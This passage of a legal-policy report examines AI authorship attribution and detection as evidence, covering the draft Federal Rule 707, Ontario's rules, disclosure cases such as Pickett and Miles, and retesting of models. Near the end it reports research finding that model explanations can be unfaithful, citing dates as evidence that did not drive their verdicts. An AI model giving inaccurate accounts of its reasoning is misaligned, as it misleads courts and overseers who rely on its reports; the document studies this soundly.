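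Leads can still harm innocent people, particularly if the same people keep turning up. A Florida deputy had already identified Dillon as a suspect through a face search while investigating a bar altercation in April 2023, and Dillon's lawyers believe he cannot have his photographs removed from the database. With anonymous texts, the burden would fall on people who write a lot in public, because models can recognize their style most easily. The dispatcher could come under suspicion whenever somebody sends an angry email about trucking. A department could reduce this harm by limiting such searches to serious crimes and recording every search, including unsuccessful ones.

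### Publishers and schools

Private organizations can act on a match without a warrant, and sometimes their mistakes lead to a criminal case. Fan describes Harvey Eugene Murphy Jr., whom a company's face-recognition program wrongly matched to an armed robber. More often, the organization imposes the penalty itself, and no judge sees the evidence unless the person sues.

In one public dispute, an author was accused of submitting an AI-written story to the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The literary magazine *Granta*, which publishes the prize's regional winners, asked Claude whether AI had written the story. The author was later cleared.

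Claude could not have settled the question either way. It has no access to the text it has produced for other users, so it can only judge from the prose whether it wrote a story. Its answer to an improvised question has no known error rate, even if a specialized detector has a very low one. Although the inference is about whether a person wrote something at all, its effect on the author is much like that of being named as the culprit.

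False corroboration can happen here too. If a reader suspects a story because its sentences sound like a chatbot's, a model may flag it for the same reason, in which case the editor should not count the model's result as independent evidence. The author's drafts, notes and saved versions would be much better evidence, as would a conversation with the author about why the story ends as it does. Some honest writers keep no drafts, so an editor should not treat a lack of them as proof that a chatbot wrote the story.

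A magazine that screens every submission will probably flag some writers wrongly, even with an accurate tool. Suppose 5,000 people send in stories they wrote themselves. A tool that wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 would cast suspicion on two or three of them. One that flags 3.4 percent, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with recent news articles that another detector had labelled human, would cast suspicion on 170. An editor could reasonably use the first tool to decide which stories to ask about. Neither tool would justify withdrawing a prize without asking the writer first. A competition open to writers across the Commonwealth would also need error rates for the varieties of English they use.

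Schools have been quicker to impose penalties, and some students have gone to court. Adelphi University found Orion Newby responsible for using AI after Turnitin's detector flagged his essay. In early 2026, a New York state judge concluded that the university's decision had no valid basis and ordered it to clear his record.

The ruling does not always bar a school from disciplining a student whose work a detector has flagged. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to order a high school to undo a student's punishment while his lawsuit continued. Turnitin had flagged his history project too, but his teacher then checked the document's revision history. He had spent about 52 minutes in the document, compared with seven to nine hours for most of his classmates, and had pasted in large pieces of text. The project also cited books that did not exist.

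Those facts did not depend on whether his prose sounded like a machine's. A student may show a short editing time because he wrote the text somewhere else and pasted it in, but he should then be able to produce the original. The invented books are harder to explain. The teacher used the detector's result as a careful detective would use a face match, as a reason to look for evidence that could have cleared the student.

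Unlike the police, a school can ask the student to explain the essay or write another one under supervision. Nervous students may do badly at both, but either test would usually reveal more about how the student works than running the essay through a second detector.

### Unmasking an anonymous critic

Independent evidence protects people whom a model has wrongly named, but not people it has correctly named who had a right to remain anonymous. US courts have a procedure for deciding when a critic should lose anonymity, and companies can avoid it by using a model to identify the critic.

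The leading case began in 2000, when Dendrite International, a software company, sued people who had criticized it under pseudonyms on a Yahoo message board. It wanted a court to make Yahoo reveal who they were. In *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court set out what a company must do first:

1. try to notify the anonymous speaker, for example by posting on the same message board, and allow time for a reply
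2. identify the exact statements it is suing over
3. show that it has a valid legal claim
4. produce enough evidence to support each part of that claim

The judge then weighs the speaker's right to anonymity against the strength of the company's case and its need for the name. Dendrite had not shown that one critic's posts had harmed it, so that critic stayed anonymous. Courts in several other states use this test or a similar one. The Delaware Supreme Court, in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), required notice and evidence but dropped the weighing step.

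Suppose that instead of making a threat, the dispatcher had posted an anonymous review on a jobs website, accusing the depot of falsifying its drivers' hours. To get his name from the website under *Dendrite*, the company would need evidence that the accusation was false and had harmed it. He could object through a lawyer without revealing who he was. But the depot's manager can paste the review into a model and have a name within minutes. In Lermen and colleagues' experiments, an attempt to identify a forum user cost at most $4. The manager does not have to notify anyone or produce evidence, and if he fires the dispatcher, the dispatcher may never learn why.

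If the model names the wrong employee, an innocent colleague suffers and the dispatcher stays hidden. But a correct identification takes away the dispatcher's anonymity even if every word of his review was true. Better accuracy helps in a threat case but makes the problem worse here, because the model identifies whistleblowers as readily as liars.

The Constitution gives the dispatcher little protection against a private employer. The First Amendment restricts the government, including courts that order a website to disclose a name, but it does not stop a manager from guessing who wrote a review. People have always made such guesses, which would be hard to forbid. Other laws may limit what the manager does with the guess. Federal labour law protects most private-sector workers who act together to complain about their working conditions, and some statutes protect people who report safety violations.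 To use these laws, the dispatcher would first have to find out that he was dismissed because of the review.

Police who use a model to unmask a critic raise a more serious concern, because the First Amendment applies to them. When an officer demands a critic's name from a website, there is a record of the demand and the website can challenge it, but an officer who asks a chatbot who wrote a post about the police chief may leave no record outside the department. Treating the chatbot's answer as only a lead would not prevent the harm, which is done once the chief has the name. The department would need to forbid officers from asking unless the text is evidence of a crime.

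A company could also take the model's guess to court. If it sues the dispatcher by name, *Dendrite*'s steps no longer clearly apply, because there is no anonymous defendant to unmask. It might instead ask the website for its records to confirm the guess. A judge should still require evidence that the review was false and harmful, because the guess doesn't show either.

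## What rules govern AI output offered at trial without an expert?

A manager or detective who asks a model who wrote something can later repeat its answer in court. If an expert witness relies on the model, Rule 702 requires the judge to check that its use is reliable. The rules are much less clear without an expert. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argues that no American evidence rule "squarely prevents" a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. His example comes from the abstract of a forthcoming article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

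### Why the existing rules may let the answer in

Suppose a detective in the depot case tells the jury that she pasted the threatening email into a model and that it returned the dispatcher's name. She doesn't claim to know how the model works, and the prosecutor calls no expert to explain it.

The dispatcher's lawyer would probably object first that this is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. If a colleague of the dispatcher had told the detective "he wrote it", the judge would normally stop the detective from repeating this, and the prosecutor would have to call the colleague. But the federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a pin on a Google Earth image was not hearsay because a program had placed it there. The Advisory Committee on Evidence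 Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, also thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't cover AI output, reasoning that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a model.

The lawyer might then object that the printout is not authentic. Rule 901 requires evidence that an item is what the party offering it claims it is. The detective can meet this requirement by testifying that she saw the answer on her screen and printed it. Her testimony shows that the model gave the answer, but not that the answer is right, so an authentic printout may still name the wrong man. A deepfake, such as a fabricated video of the dispatcher at the depot gate, poses the opposite problem because the video itself is not what it appears to be.

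Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate the result of a process or system by describing it and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The judge only has to decide whether a reasonable juror could find that it does. A judge who thought there was a 30 percent chance that the model was accurate could still let the jury hear its answer if a reasonable juror could disagree, but would have to exclude it under Rule 702's more-likely-than-not standard. Rule 902(13) also allows a written certificate from a qualified person to replace a live authentication witness.

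Rule 702 applies to witnesses who testify as experts, but the detective is only reporting what she saw on a screen. The committee gives the example of a face-recognition operator who merely "pressed the button". Rule 701 stops ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that need specialized knowledge, but the prosecutor could argue that the opinion came from the model, not the detective.

A judge could still exclude the AI output. She might treat it as expert testimony offered without an expert, or decide under Rule 403 that the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value. But no rule clearly requires her to test the model's reliability first, so two judges could reach opposite rulings on the same output.

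### The version published in 2025

The committee's solution was a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* quotes the two-sentence text. Under the first sentence, if a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, and that evidence would fall under Rule 702 if it came from a witness, the court could admit it only if it met Rule 702's reliability requirements. The second sentence exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments".

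The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* gives the basic argument for the rule, that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should therefore meet the same standard. Grimm and Grossman (2026), a former federal judge and a computer scientist who have written widely on AI evidence, wrote in support because so many earlier comments had been negative.

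Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. It could have covered faxes, emails and copies of a phone's contents, and it was unclear which instruments counted as simple. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor whose advice seems to have carried particular weight, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Her phrase would cover a report from Cellebrite, a tool police use to examine phones, that picks out the dispatcher's key contacts. It would not cover a copy of his messages, because the copy contains no conclusion by the software.

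Other critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to use AI without experts. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the rule would probably bring more unreliable evidence into trials. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", and she seems to be right about the present law, since the detective can already offer the model's answer under a weaker test. The critics could still be right about what lawyers would do, because a lawyer who would hesitate to try this today might feel safer with a rule that set out how to do it.

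Some also objected to borrowing the test from Rule 702. One submission to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules for its January 2026 hearing argued that readers should not have to translate standards written for human experts into standards for models and algorithms. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, saw a practical difficulty with writing separate standards for AI, because many experts use AI and their testimony would then have to pass two tests.

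### Is there a problem to solve?

The American Bar Association called proposed Rule 707 redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Justice Department told the committee that it would rather have no Rule 707. It argued that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence, and that the problem of AI evidence without an expert has yet to appear in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, disagreed, saying that defenders already see such evidence in their cases. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also thought the problem was current, especially in criminal cases. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since federal prosecutors would often offer such evidence and defenders would have to answer it.

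Two of the best-known rulings on AI output give the Justice Department some support. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a trial judge in Washington State refused to let a murder defendant show jurors a video that AI software had sharpened, because forensic video analysts had not accepted the technique. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert in a New York dispute over a trust had checked his calculations with Microsoft's Copilot and could not remember what he had asked it. The judge put one question to Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that a judge should hold a *Frye* hearing before admitting it. Both cases involved an expert witness, so the judges could apply their ordinary tests for expert evidence without a new rule.

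But a shortage of rulings is weak evidence that the problem is rare. A judge usually rules only when a lawyer objects, and most criminal cases end in a guilty plea before anyone has tested the evidence. The argument from Rule 611 has a further weakness, because it leaves the judge free to decide whether to require an expert.

### What the committee changed

For its May 2026 meeting, the committee had three possible redrafts of Rule 707. One required an expert to establish that the AI was reliable before the judge could admit its output. Another also required an expert at trial, so that the other side would have somebody to cross-examine. That requirement would have made Rule 707 almost the same as Rule 702. Members preferred the third, which ordinarily requires an expert but allows exceptions.

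| | Published in August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" | A product of "artificial intelligence" |
| Reliability test | Refers to Rule 702 | Writes out Rule 702's four requirements |
| Expert | Not required | Ordinarily required to establish reliability |
| Notice to the other side | None in the rule | Required, with a fair opportunity to respond |
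| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a judge may accept without proof |
| Definition | None | Taken from a 2020 statute on AI |

The party offering the evidence must show, as it would for expert testimony, that the evidence will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. Under the committee's draft note, evidence that passes this test would automatically satisfy Rule 901(b)(9), but satisfying that rule alone would no longer be enough for admission.

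### The depot email under the redraft

The rule covers only output that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A judge would probably treat a model's answer that the threat sounds like the dispatcher as expert opinion, because the answer comes from statistical training on the writing of an enormous number of people. The prosecutor might argue that the rule doesn't apply, comparing a model given the dispatcher's forum posts to a colleague who has read his emails for years and may be able to say, without being an expert, that the threat sounds like him. That comparison is weak because the colleague is drawing on ordinary experience that jurors share and can question her about.

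A language model would easily meet the definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" to pursue objectives that people set. An older authorship program that uses punctuation and word length to choose between two suspects arguably makes a prediction too, but the prosecutor could call it ordinary statistics. If the judge agreed, Rule 707 would not apply, and the detective could repeat the program's result under the present weak test. Roth's phrase would have avoided this argument, because the program plainly reaches a conclusion.

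The prosecutor would have to tell the defence in advance that she planned to use the model's answer. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not discover until the trial that he needs an expert. The dispatcher's lawyer, for example, might hear the detective testify and only then decide to show the jury the model's output when someone repeats the question.

The exemption for facts that need no proof would not help the prosecutor, because whether a model can identify the author of a threat is open to dispute. The committee meant the exemption for facts such as distances on Google Maps, which courts already accept without evidence.

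She would therefore ordinarily need an expert to explain how the model reliably produced the name. Roth pointed out that the redraft refers to "providing" an expert, which might mean only a sworn statement. If so, the jury could still hear the answer from the detective alone, after the expert had satisfied the judge. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof of reliability, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate.

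The draft note lists what a judge should usually consider, and the model would do badly on most of it:

- **Training data.** The judge should ask whether the data represent the people involved in the case. Fable 5.2's training data probably include far more writing by the dispatcher than by the rest of the night shift, so the model is more likely to name him than an equally plausible colleague.
- **Validation.** The tests should resemble the case at hand, and Desai and colleagues did not test models on short threats.
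- **Records.** The judge should ask what the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result. Fable 5.2 often changes its answer when someone repeats the question, so if the detective asked six times and kept one printout, nobody could tell how often the model had named someone else.
- **Independent access.** People other than the developer should have evaluated the system, and the other side should be able to use it. Commercial chatbots do fairly well here, since the dispatcher's lawyer can open an account and university researchers have tested them. Software that a company sells only to police would do worse.
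- **Explanation.** The other side should know about as much about how and why the process works as it would learn from a human expert.

The last of these could exclude language models altogether, because under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The committee attributes the difficulty to machines that have developed "the ability to program itself", which is a strange description of a language model. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody can yet read from those numbers exactly why it produced one name rather than another. Any explanation it generates when asked may not give the real reasons.

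But the note also suggests that an expert can address this problem by describing how developers trained the system and using validation studies to show that it rarely makes mistakes. This seems right, and PCAST took the same approach to fingerprint examiners. A prosecutor who wants to use a language model therefore depends almost entirely on the validation studies.

The committee does not say how low a "low rate of error" must be. If a judge adopted PCAST's minimum and required the upper confidence bound on the false-positive rate to be below 5 percent, an analyst would need to test the method on at least 59 comparable threats by people other than the suspect without one false attribution. Until someone does such a test, a judge who followed the redraft should keep the dispatcher's name from the jury, although under the present rules the judge could let the detective say it.

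The note suggests that a judge who admits the answer tell jurors not to assume it is reliable merely because a machine produced it. The defence could also challenge the answer by showing that the model had given inconsistent answers. The redraft would not affect an arrest or search warrant because, like most of the federal rules, it applies only at trial.

### The decision to wait

In May 2026 the committee agreed that the redraft differed enough from the published version to need a new round of public comment, but decided not to start one yet. Members first wanted to hear from technical experts about the definition of AI, and from lawyers about how a party might prove AI output reliable. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version would take more than three years to come into effect. That may be long enough to find out whether the problem is real, but if it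 is, the delay would harm defendants.

PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) reports that the committee set its next meeting for October 15 in Boston and planned a symposium on Rule 707 and a separate draft rule about deepfakes. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, describes the symposium's purpose as deciding whether the rules are needed and, if so, how to make them workable.

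Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that work on AI rules had stalled by early November amid protests from lawyers and judges. A federal judge who must rule on the detective's printout in the next few years will therefore probably have to apply the existing rules, perhaps using the draft note as a guide to what to ask.

### Treating the model as an absent witness

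Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI. Unless an exception applied, the detective could not repeat the model's output at trial, just as she could not repeat what the dispatcher's colleague told her.

Lawyers already know how to use the hearsay rule, which is one attraction of this approach. The dispatcher's lawyer would not need to understand language models to object as soon as the detective began, "I asked ChatGPT, and it said". The prosecutor would then have to find an exception or call an expert. In federal courts, experts may base an opinion on hearsay if others in their field would reasonably do so, and Rule 702 would apply to the expert's conclusions.

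The inability to question a source is usually a reason to be more careful about admitting its statements. The hearsay rule, for example, covers statements by people who have since died. The committee thinks the present rule does not fit AI because nobody can cross-examine a model, but that is not a strong objection to changing the rule.

The hearsay exceptions are a greater difficulty, because several depend on ideas about human honesty that have no bearing on whether a model can recognize a writer. Courts admit what people say in the shock of an accident because the speakers have had no time to invent a story, and they admit some damaging confessions because people seldom lie to their own disadvantage. The most useful exception would probably be Rule 807, which admits hearsay that has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness and is better evidence than the party could reasonably get elsewhere.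 To decide whether a model's answer is trustworthy, a judge would need to ask about validation, error rates and similar cases, the same questions she would ask under Rule 707.

Bellin's proposal might still work better in an ordinary trial, because it excludes such output by default and doesn't depend on a lawyer recognizing that a chatbot's answer resembles expert testimony. But judges would have to apply the business records exception strictly. A police department that ran every anonymous threat through a model might claim that the answers were routine records, and qualifying for the exception would be poor evidence that they were correct.

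### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario has gone further than the US committee with rules for civil cases. In July 2025, a group led by Justice Peter Lauwers of the province's Court of Appeal asked for comments on four proposals. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the group then heavily amended the proposals and sent them to the attorney general, with revised wording due in November.

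When a party acknowledges that AI produced its evidence, the court may require the party to identify the system, the training data, the inputs and the prompts, and to show that the output is valid and reliable. The court should also look for bias, including discrimination that Ontario's human rights code prohibits. These requirements, unlike those in the federal redraft, apply whether or not the output resembles expert testimony. Under a separate rule, the court presumes that AI material is inadmissible if the party did not disclose that it came from AI.

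The 2025 wording, reproduced in the Law Commission of Ontario's *Consultation on proposals for Rules of Civil Procedure relating to evidence* (2025), would have required parties in every case to identify the software and the "categories of data" used to train it. The commission supported the idea but thought such categories could be too broad to be useful. If the software were a chatbot, a company might answer "text from the internet", and the dispatcher's lawyer still would not know whether the model had been trained on his client's forum posts. The commission also warned that "valid" might mean only that a system works as its designers intended, and that laboratory results can differ greatly from results elsewhere.

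Ontario's lawyers disagreed about experts much as American lawyers did. In *Rules of Civil Procedure Relating to Evidence and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Ontario Bar Association opposed admitting an AI-generated report without a human expert, because a person understands the duty to tell the truth and a court can hold that person accountable. For factual evidence, however, the association suggested that courts might approve some programs in advance, or accept a reusable certificate that a program gives reliable results when used properly. That could save money with stable software but would suit authorship models poorly, because their accuracy changes with each version and depends heavily on who wrote the text.

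The most distinctive part of Ontario's plan is its treatment of prompts. Lauwers gives the example of asking an AI to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues, or instead to compare the employee's lack of productivity. The second wording encourages an unfavourable answer. But a lawyer's prompts may also reveal how the lawyer plans to argue the case, and solicitor-client privilege may protect those prompts. The draft therefore gives the other side no automatic right to see them, but if a party keeps its prompts secret, the judge may refuse to admit the output.

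Suppose the depot were in Ontario and the company sued the dispatcher over the anonymous review accusing it of falsifying drivers' hours. If the company's lawyers had asked a model, "Which of our dispatchers wrote this?", the question would have ruled out drivers, warehouse staff and former employees. The judge could insist on seeing the question before deciding whether to admit the answer.

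## How can a person contest a model that has named them?

Suppose detectives arrest the dispatcher after a model names him as the author of the depot email. To contest that answer, his lawyer needs:

- notice that the police used a model
- the exact prompt and the full output, including any stated confidence
- the model's version and settings
- any other names it returned, in that run or in others
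- access to the same model for retesting
- money for an expert who can do the retesting

American law guarantees only part of this list, and mostly for people facing criminal charges. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment. A second run that named one of the dispatcher's colleagues would probably qualify. But a detective who thinks of the model as a source of leads may never mention that run to the prosecutors. Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure also lets defendants inspect documents and test results that are material to their defence, if the government has them. It does not cover information that only the vendor holds. The notice clause in draft Rule 707 would apply only to AI output that a party plans to offer at trial.

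Many defendants plead guilty before they can challenge the model. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose evidence that could discredit their witnesses before a defendant pleads guilty. Poor defendants may also need the state to pay for an expert. *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985) required the state to provide a psychiatrist for a poor defendant whose sanity was a significant issue, and many courts have extended this to other experts if the defendant shows a need. A lawyer who doesn't know that the police used a model will struggle to show that need.

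If the company dismisses the dispatcher and nobody charges him, he has no general right to any of this. He would have to find grounds to sue, then ask for the records in that lawsuit.

### Trade secrets and DNA software

Vendors of forensic software often object that disclosure would reveal their trade secrets. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) addresses this objection at length. Two gunmen had fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Some of the DNA samples from the weapons and a ski mask were unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, calculates likelihood ratios for small or mixed samples, and it linked Pickett to a revolver and the mask.

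Pickett's lawyers asked for the program's source code. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics and the prosecution's expert, replied that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and would find the code valuable. He said the defence already had more than thirty validation studies and publications, and that one person would need about eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines. The company offered to let an expert inspect the code under video surveillance, taking notes only by hand, with an automatic $1,000,000 penalty for breaking the agreement. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, said that a proper inspection would involve running the code, and doubted that any expert would accept those terms.

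The court ruled for Pickett. A judge can protect a company's secrets with a protective order, which limits who may see the code and what they may do with it. The court wrote that intellectual property law exists to stop competitors from stealing commercial information and "was never meant to justify concealing relevant information" from parties to a criminal case. A defendant must still show a particularized need for the material. To decide this, a judge considers how specific the request is, how far expert evidence supports it, what safeguards are available, and anything else particular to the case.

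Earlier reviews of source code influenced the judges, who said the reviews had revealed errors in a breathalyzer, in a DNA program used in New York City, and in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. The companies and prosecutors dispute parts of this account. STRmix (2021) replied that several briefs in the case contained incorrect information about its software. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that the prosecutors asked the court to reconsider for a similar reason. In a later case, the State of New Jersey argued that the large number of tests on samples with known answers showed that STRmix was reliable, and denied that source-code review had uncovered catastrophic errors.

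Tests with known answers are the best way to find out whether a coding error matters. But they can miss a fault that appears only in unusual samples, and they may not cover the software version used in the case. Upturn, a group that works on fairness in technology, pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's samples was newer than every validation study the prosecution had cited.

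Source code would be much less useful to the dispatcher, because the code that runs a language model is the same whichever name it produces. An expert would learn more from running the model and finding out whether its training data included the dispatcher's forum posts and anything by his colleagues. A vendor would probably call the training data a trade secret too. Under the approach in *Pickett*, the dispatcher could more easily justify asking whether the data included the trucking forum than demanding all the training data.

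### When the police say it was only a lead

Prosecutors have also argued that they do not have to disclose much about a tool they do not plan to mention at trial. New Jersey's courts considered this argument in two face-recognition cases.

*State v. Arteaga* began with the armed robbery of a phone store in 2019. According to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), police had little evidence against Francisco Arteaga besides a match between his mugshot and grainy footage. He said he had never been to New Jersey. A trial judge refused his request for details of the search that produced the match, but an appeals court reversed that decision in an opinion by Mawla (2023). It granted him all thirteen items he had requested, including the source code, the error rates, every edited copy of the photograph, the full list of candidates and the analyst's qualifications.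 Arteaga had already spent years in jail and took a plea deal, so no jury heard how the software had performed.

The state's highest court narrowed that ruling in June 2026 in *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026), a case about a fatal shooting in Jersey City five years earlier. An informant who had not seen the shooting recognized a man in footage from nearby, knew him only as "Fat Daddy", and gave police an Instagram username. Police ran the profile photograph through face recognition, which led them to Miles. His sister and a former girlfriend later identified him in images from about ninety minutes before the shooting, but no witness identified him as the gunman.

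The prosecutors handed over four pages of results. In one search, Miles ranked eighth out of ten candidates. In another, the top five results were all different images of him. The State Police had no record of a request in the case, and the public defender's office said it was unclear where the results had come from.

The prosecutors argued that the search was irrelevant because they would not use it at trial and the informant's tip would have led them to Miles anyway. The court unanimously disagreed, saying that details of the search could help Miles challenge the identifications, question how well the police had investigated, and suggest that someone else was guilty. This reasoning would apply well to a language model. If detectives treat the dispatcher's name as a lead and then find witnesses who agree with it, he needs to know what the detectives believed before they spoke to the witnesses.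 As *Osorio v. Kilmer* showed, a court may also need that information to judge whether a warrant was valid.

The table applies the ruling to the depot email. A judge would first have to extend it from faces to writing.

| Information in *Miles* | Equivalent for the depot email | Would prosecutors have to disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software maker, version and error rates | Model, version, settings and test results | Yes |
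| Original and edited photographs | The text that the detective pasted in, and the prompt | Yes |
| Other possible matches | Every name from every run | Yes |
| The operator's report and training | Who ran the model, and their notes | Yes |
| Source code and other proprietary information | Training data and the model's internal numbers | Only if the dispatcher shows a particularized need |

The court sent the last question back to the trial judge, partly because Miles's lawyer did not know whether the source code would help. Even the state's attorney general had accepted that prosecutors should disclose basic facts about how police used the software.

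EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, describes the ruling in *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) as covering any use of the technology in a criminal case. The court was slightly more cautious, rejecting a fixed checklist and saying that the basic information will "in most cases" be the minimum needed for a fair trial. The ACLU of New Jersey called the decision one of the first of its kind by a state's highest court, so defendants elsewhere cannot assume that their own courts will follow it (see also Lesley, 2026, *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*).

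### Cybercheck

A judge can also respond to a vendor's secrecy by excluding the output from the trial. Cybercheck, a tool from the Canadian company Global Intelligence, searches online data and reports whether a suspect's devices were near a crime scene at a particular time. Police departments in several US states bought its reports, and prosecutors in Akron, Ohio, used them in murder cases. Defence lawyers complained that they could not trace the data behind the reports or check how the software produced them.

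NBC News reported in 2024 that an Akron judge had blocked a Cybercheck analysis because the company's founder, Adam Mosher, refused to disclose its methodology. A judge in New York had excluded another because prosecutors had not shown that the tool was reliable or well accepted.

Excluding the output is a simpler answer to the trade-secret argument than disputing the terms of an inspection. The vendor may keep its secret, but the prosecutor then loses the evidence. But exclusion works only when someone offers the output at trial. If the police used a Cybercheck report only to choose a suspect, there would be nothing to exclude, and the defendant would need the kind of disclosure that the court ordered in *Miles*.

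### Running the model again

If the dispatcher's lawyer learns which model the police used, the obvious next step is to give it the email again. The 1,240 Reddit comments that Desai and colleagues ran through Fable 5.2 five times suggest how much this might reveal:

| Result over five runs | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 310 | 25.0% |
| Right one to four times | 146 | 11.8% |
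| Wrong every time | 784 | 63.2% |

The model's overall accuracy stayed between 29.9 and 31.1 percent in every run, but the model gave the same name all five times for only 32.6 percent of comments. When the name changed, it usually switched from one wrong name to another.

It would help the dispatcher if the model gave a different name when asked again. When all five answers agreed, they were right 77 percent of the time. When they did not, any one answer was right only about 8 percent of the time, judging from the figures. But agreement would not prove that he wrote the email. The percentages also depend on the mix of writers, because the model was right all five times for 93 percent of comments from the users most familiar to it and for 0.4 percent of those from unfamiliar users.

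The lawyer would also have to reproduce the detective's method closely. In another experiment, the researchers gave 500 Reddit comments to Fable 5.2 with two prompts, both through a direct connection and through Claude Code. The sample included an unusually large share of familiar writers.

| Prompt and connection | Comments for which it gave a name | Correct names |
|---|---|---|
| Short question, Claude Code | 34 | 22 |
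| Short question, direct | 296 | 157 |
| Full research prompt, Claude Code | 291 | 145 |
| Full research prompt, direct | 480 | 181 |

A lawyer who types a short question into Claude Code might get a refusal even though the detective got a name from the same model. Most of the refusals cited the harm of naming the wrong person. Such a refusal does not show that the detective's answer was wrong, because differences in how the two accessed the model and worded their questions can explain the refusal.

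A more useful test than repeating the same question is to collect angry emails about night shifts that other people are known to have written, and count how often the model attributes them to the dispatcher. If it names him for 6 out of 60, it tends to associate him with this kind of complaint, and its attribution of the depot email to him is much weaker evidence. The expert running the test should fix the number of texts and runs in advance and keep every answer. Under the federal rules, the defence generally has to disclose its tests only if it plans to use them at trial, so the lawyer can look for this weakness without having to give the prosecutor an unfavourable result.

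### After the vendor retires the model

All of these tests require the model to be available. Commercial vendors often withdraw older versions within a few years, and criminal cases can last longer. Police ran the searches in *Miles* in 2021, and the parties were still arguing about disclosure in 2026.

Once a vendor switches off a model, an expert can test only its successor, which is a poor substitute because accuracy can differ greatly between versions. If the two models name different people, either may be wrong. If they name the same person, they may both have learned the connection from the same training data.

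The Constitution gives defendants little protection when evidence is lost. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), losing material that might have helped the defence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. A detective who used a commercial chatbot that the vendor later retired would rarely have acted in bad faith.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (internal numbers) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Outsiders cannot run a retired model, but a court could ask the company to repeat a test on it. Police could make retirement less of a problem by repeating the query several times on the day they first run it, including on comparison texts, and saving everything. If they save only a name and the model can no longer be run, a judge has a good reason to exclude the answer, because the defence cannot test it.

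### Does the model's explanation help?

An explanation at least gives the lawyer something specific to check. As an earlier section described, Gemini 4 Argon found support for about 96 percent of the factual claims it could assess in explanations by four models. But each explanation contained on average only 0.42 claims that could be checked against outside sources, and most of the other observations described the text or speculated about its author. Gemini was also checking some of its own claims, and none of the explanations came from Fable 5.2.

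A model can make true claims and still name the wrong person. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named the right reviewer for about 5 percent of the conference reviews, yet it made roughly a quarter of the claims that Gemini extracted. If it also made a quarter of the claims that Gemini checked, then more than four-fifths of its claims had support, even if every unsupported claim was DeepSeek's. A model could correctly state that the dispatcher complains about night shifts and uses British spelling, and be wrong about who wrote the email.

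An explanation may also be unfaithful, meaning that the reasons it gives did not actually influence the answer. Desai and colleagues tested this on the simpler question of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In 9.5 percent of Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts, a date was given as evidence that the text was older than language models. The researchers then took 190 documents that mentioned a year and changed every year to 2026. At most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, no more than when they ran the original documents twice. So the dates seldom decided the answer, although the explanations sometimes cited them as evidence.

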